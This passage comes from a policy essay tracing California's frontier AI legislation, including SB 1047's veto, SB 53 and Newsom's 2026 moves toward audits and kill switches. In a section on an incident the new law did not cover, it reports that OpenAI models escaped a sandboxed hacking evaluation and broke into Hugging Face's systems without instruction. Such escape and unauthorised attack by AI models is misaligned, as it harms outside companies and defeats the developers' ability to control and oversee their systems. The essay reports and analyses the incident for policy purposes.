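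Some of the bill's industry opponents were more flexible. In a September veto request published by the trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition said it would support "something similar in California" the following year, perhaps building on the new federal safety guidance. This position is difficult to reconcile with a principled objection to state regulation. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the California members who had opposed SB 1047 to pass the parts they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

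Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful". In *Lies and deception*, a critical review of the campaign against the bill, Lovely noted that Pelosi had cited Li and the House members, and that OpenAI had then cited Pelosi and the House members. Pelosi's opposition thus made the campaign more prominent but added few new arguments.

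Politico reported that Pelosi might have another motive for opposing the bill, since Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected this on KQED: "They don't know what they're talking about." She said her position had "nothing to do with elections".

### The claim that developers could go to prison

Y Combinator's letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false even before the August amendments. As Wiener explained, the perjury penalty then in the bill applied only to people who knowingly made a false statement under oath, so it would not have covered an honest mistake about what a model might do.

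In June, Andreessen Horowitz had described the perjury rule more accurately, writing in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail. In its August letter to Wiener, the firm granted that he was "generally correct" about perjury but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about future risks. A startup critic named Lengerich made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, saying that perjury is better suited to statements about the past than to forecasts.

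This narrower concern was reasonable. Anthropic also wanted the criminal penalties gone, and by mid-August they were.

Y Combinator also warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as a social media recommendation algorithm. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but its duties applied only to models above the computing and cost thresholds, which would have excluded ordinary software.

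### Support from Anthropic, Musk and researchers

Anthropic was the only major developer to set out in detail the changes that would win its support. In a July letter, it wrote that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form". It wanted to drop the proposed regulator, let companies decide what went into their safety plans, and limit most enforcement to cases where a catastrophe had occurred. It considered the field too new for "prescriptive" enforcement before any harm had occurred.

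In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (it had asked for 15 days), the checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. It also feared that unclear audit requirements could distract auditors from safety.

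Even so, Anthropic expected the burden to be feasible for companies like itself. This is some of the best evidence for Wiener's description of the final bill, because Anthropic expected to have to comply. But it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so its costs would have been lower than those of a rival without one. Anthropic also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the scale of the opposition, saying they had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late.

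Elon Musk of xAI also backed the bill, though he called it "a tough call", according to KQED. Some opponents liked parts of the bill. Lofgren supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and she and Eshoo later praised the new public reporting requirements. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower rules in their long letters to lawmakers.

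Wiener was not alone in calling the bill light touch. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "remarkably light-touch" in their letter of support, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, like Hinton, are AI researchers, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard. The four cited the absence of licensing and strict liability, as Wiener had, and added that companies would assess their own risks. They wrote on 7 August, before the amendments, so they were describing the stricter version that Anthropic had declined to support. In June, the California State Assembly's committee staff had called the requirements "not onerous".

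Supporters also claimed that the public backed the bill. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The figure is weak evidence of how voters would have judged the bill after hearing both sides, because it comes from a co-sponsor and without the wording of the question.

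## Newsom's veto and the later history of the claim

In his veto message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) made two main objections to SB 1047. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used an AI system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

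Newsom's worry about false security is consistent with the "light touch" description. He accepted that the duties would fall only on the largest models, as Wiener had always said, but saw this as a weakness. The state could not have lowered the bill's $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

"Stringent standards" contradicts Wiener's description, but Newsom did not say which standards he meant, and he never mentioned the audits, the shutdown capability or the penalties. His phrase "basic functions" also suggests that the bill regulated each use of a model, when most of its duties fell on the model's developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. Newsom was right that the developer would have had to test the model even if customers used it only for email. But the developer of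 a general-purpose model cannot know in advance what customers will do with it, and a model that writes good emails may also be able to help with a cyberattack.

Wiener thought the veto message contradicted itself. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed up the criticism as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two objections are consistent, though, if the law should sort AI systems by risk instead of size. Such a law would cover some small models that SB 1047 left out and exempt some harmless uses of large ones. It would probably also bind many more companies and require regulators to judge particular uses, so Newsom was not simply asking for a lighter bill.

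He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Like Wiener, he wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Although his veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, he also rejected the company's main argument against the bill, that California had no role where AI affected national security.

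Newsom asked instead for a law based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked such a basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill. His statement described the bill's safeguards as "common sense" but did not use the words "light touch". He stressed that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

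### The political pressure on Newsom

Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* gave a more political explanation, calling the veto one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year". The technology industry is a large source of California's tax revenue, and the investor Kim-Mai Cutler told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that so much of the industry opposed. Some of the opponents' lobbyists had ties to him. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill. So did Pelosi, who was close to Newsom and praised the veto within an hour.

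Catie Stewart, a consultant who had once worked for Wiener, pointed to Newsom's presidential ambitions and the risk of angering technology donors. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" and noted that the governor had signed many other AI bills that month.

Most of this is opinion from people with a stake in the outcome, and none of them could know why Newsom vetoed the bill. The best evidence of his reasons is what he said that September to Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and a close friend. He told Benioff that California dominated AI and "I don't want to lose that competitiveness". He raised the same concern more mildly in his veto message, in a line about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Both statements show that Newsom worried regulation could hurt the industry, but neither shows that SB 1047 was burdensome.

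Some critics thought the final bill required too little. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has written a book attacking the AI industry, told KQED that the bill "was watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic.

### The narrower law of 2025

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he promised that a group of experts would develop "common sense guardrails", Politico reported. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of the bill, doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be "ironic" to design safeguards without the people who were building AI.

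The group favoured several of Wiener's ideas. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), its March 2025 draft asked lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks, setting up independent evaluation of models and protecting whistleblowers. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, the kind of evidence Newsom had found missing.

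Wiener based much of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the group's work. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and handle safety incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, a CalMatters story (Kuang, 2026), describes such a risk as an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion, twice SB 1047's figure for cyberattacks.

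| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Assess risks from internal use | Yes, before most internal use | Send the state summaries of any assessments |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
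| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Yes | No |
| Check cloud customers | Yes | No |

An Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the reporting deadlines. Wiener gave Anthropic the 15 days it had asked for in 2024. SB 53 also kept the plan for CalCompute.

In one respect, SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, while SB 1047 generally required harm or an imminent threat before a penalty could be sought. But SB 53 imposes far fewer duties, and they mostly concern what a company discloses. Kuang called the law a compromise that required transparency "rather than regulatory control".

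Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies to SB 53, because its main duties also fall only on large developers. A small, specialised model that could do great damage would fall outside SB 53, as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. Newsom had criticised this focus on size a year earlier, but he accepted it when he signed SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, while OpenAI opposed it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that its authors had traded away safety and liability provisions.

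Wiener's office said that SB 53 codified voluntary commitments, as it had said of SB 1047, and this time the description was more accurate. In Seoul the companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which is SB 53's main requirement. The law leaves out the audits, shutdown capability and checks on cloud customers, which they had never promised. Only its rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers clearly went beyond the pledges.

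### An incident the new law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability, but it had not told them to attack another company.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even reportable incidents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

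Wiener still defended the law at that point, telling KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". By September he was more critical, and in Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, he called it a mistake that California had ended up with the narrower law.

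SB 1047 might well have required OpenAI to report the event, because the models had acted without a user's request. A reportable event also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. An unplanned attack on another company by models that had escaped their developer's controls is strong evidence of increased risk, though OpenAI could have argued that the event didn't meet this condition because nobody was hurt.

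It is less clear that the earlier bill would have prevented the attack. Its rule on internal use exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing, but its duties before training would still have applied. An auditor may or may not have noticed a weakness in the test environment.

The incident changed OpenAI's position more visibly than Wiener's. The company had wanted to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

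### Newsom returns to audits and the kill switch

In early September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a system for certifying organisations that check AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, as Kuang pointed out. SB 1047 would have required this, and Illinois passed such a requirement in 2026.

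On 18 September Newsom went further, in an order that the Governor of California published as *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file;
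- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control over a model.

The order also set deadlines in May and December 2027 for the agency to implement the audit laws. It imposed no duties on AI companies. Newsom used it to praise "common sense regulations", a phrase close to the one Wiener had used for SB 1047, but he did not mention the bill or his veto.

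The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accused Newsom of reversing himself. Its commentary, *California's AI Contradiction*, described SB 1047 as "sweeping" and approved of the veto, but argued that the order on state purchasing he signed 18 months later, in March 2026, imposed stringent standards without the evidence he had once demanded. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework*, called that order "legally modest" because it asked two departments to recommend certifications for companies selling AI to the state. R Street's comparison is weak because a purchasing rule for government suppliers is very different from a safety law for frontier models.

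The charge fits the September order better, because Newsom was now exploring how to require audits and a kill switch, both of which he had vetoed. He could fairly reply that his veto message had objected to neither, and that he had asked for evidence, which the events of 2026 supplied. The order is harder to reconcile with his complaint that SB 1047 focused on the largest models, because the plan for on-site verifiers covers only large frontier developers.

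The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state-set standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

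If the Legislature enacts these proposals, they will go well beyond SB 1047. That bill let each developer write its own safety protocol. It required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not let a state official directly order a shutdown. Applying the standards to all AI companies would also address Newsom's earlier complaint about small models, but it would mean regulating many more businesses.

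### Wiener's language in 2026

Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress in 2026. In an undated policy document, *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, his campaign called him the first American legislator to "pass sweeping AI guardrails". SB 53 was the only frontier safety bill he had passed into law, so "sweeping" described a law much narrower than SB 1047, the bill he had called "light touch". The document's next paragraph promises "common sense guard rails" in Congress. As in 2024, his campaign wanted the rules to sound reasonable while presenting them as a large achievement.

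Wiener's campaign platform describes SB 1047 as a bill that made developers "accept liability for harms caused by their systems". In 2024, he had instead stressed how little liability the bill would create. The platform's summary could easily mislead a voter about what the bill did.

The campaign's argument for putting the labs' promises into law was almost unchanged. "Every major lab has already promised to protect the public from catastrophic risks," it wrote, and it was time to make those promises law. But its proposals were stricter than before, and included a federal regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks and steep fines. If a company repeatedly and wilfully violated the rules, courts could stop its development work until it complied.

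In September Wiener and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois also asked the companies directly to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, outsiders would verify the agreement, and it would not replace legislation. Wiener had argued for two years that voluntary promises were not enough, and the verification was meant to address that problem.

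Wiener won the election on 3 November, although Pelosi had endorsed his opponent. Soon afterwards he told MIT Technology Review that he supported a powerful federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). His model for the regulator was a proposal by Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In the same interview, Wiener rejected criticism of the more than $3 million his campaign had received from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. He said the group backed him because of his record on AI.

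Testing, audits, whistleblower protections and the kill switch were all in SB 1047. The regulator resembles the Frontier Model Division that Wiener gave up in August 2024, but with national reach and probably much more power.

At an event on 3 December, Wiener went further, saying "we are running out of time" and calling for action within the first 100 days of the new Congress (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards existed, if it was ever allowed, and to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training. In 2024 he had said he rejected licensing because it would give the government control over training, and his new proposals would give it some of that control.
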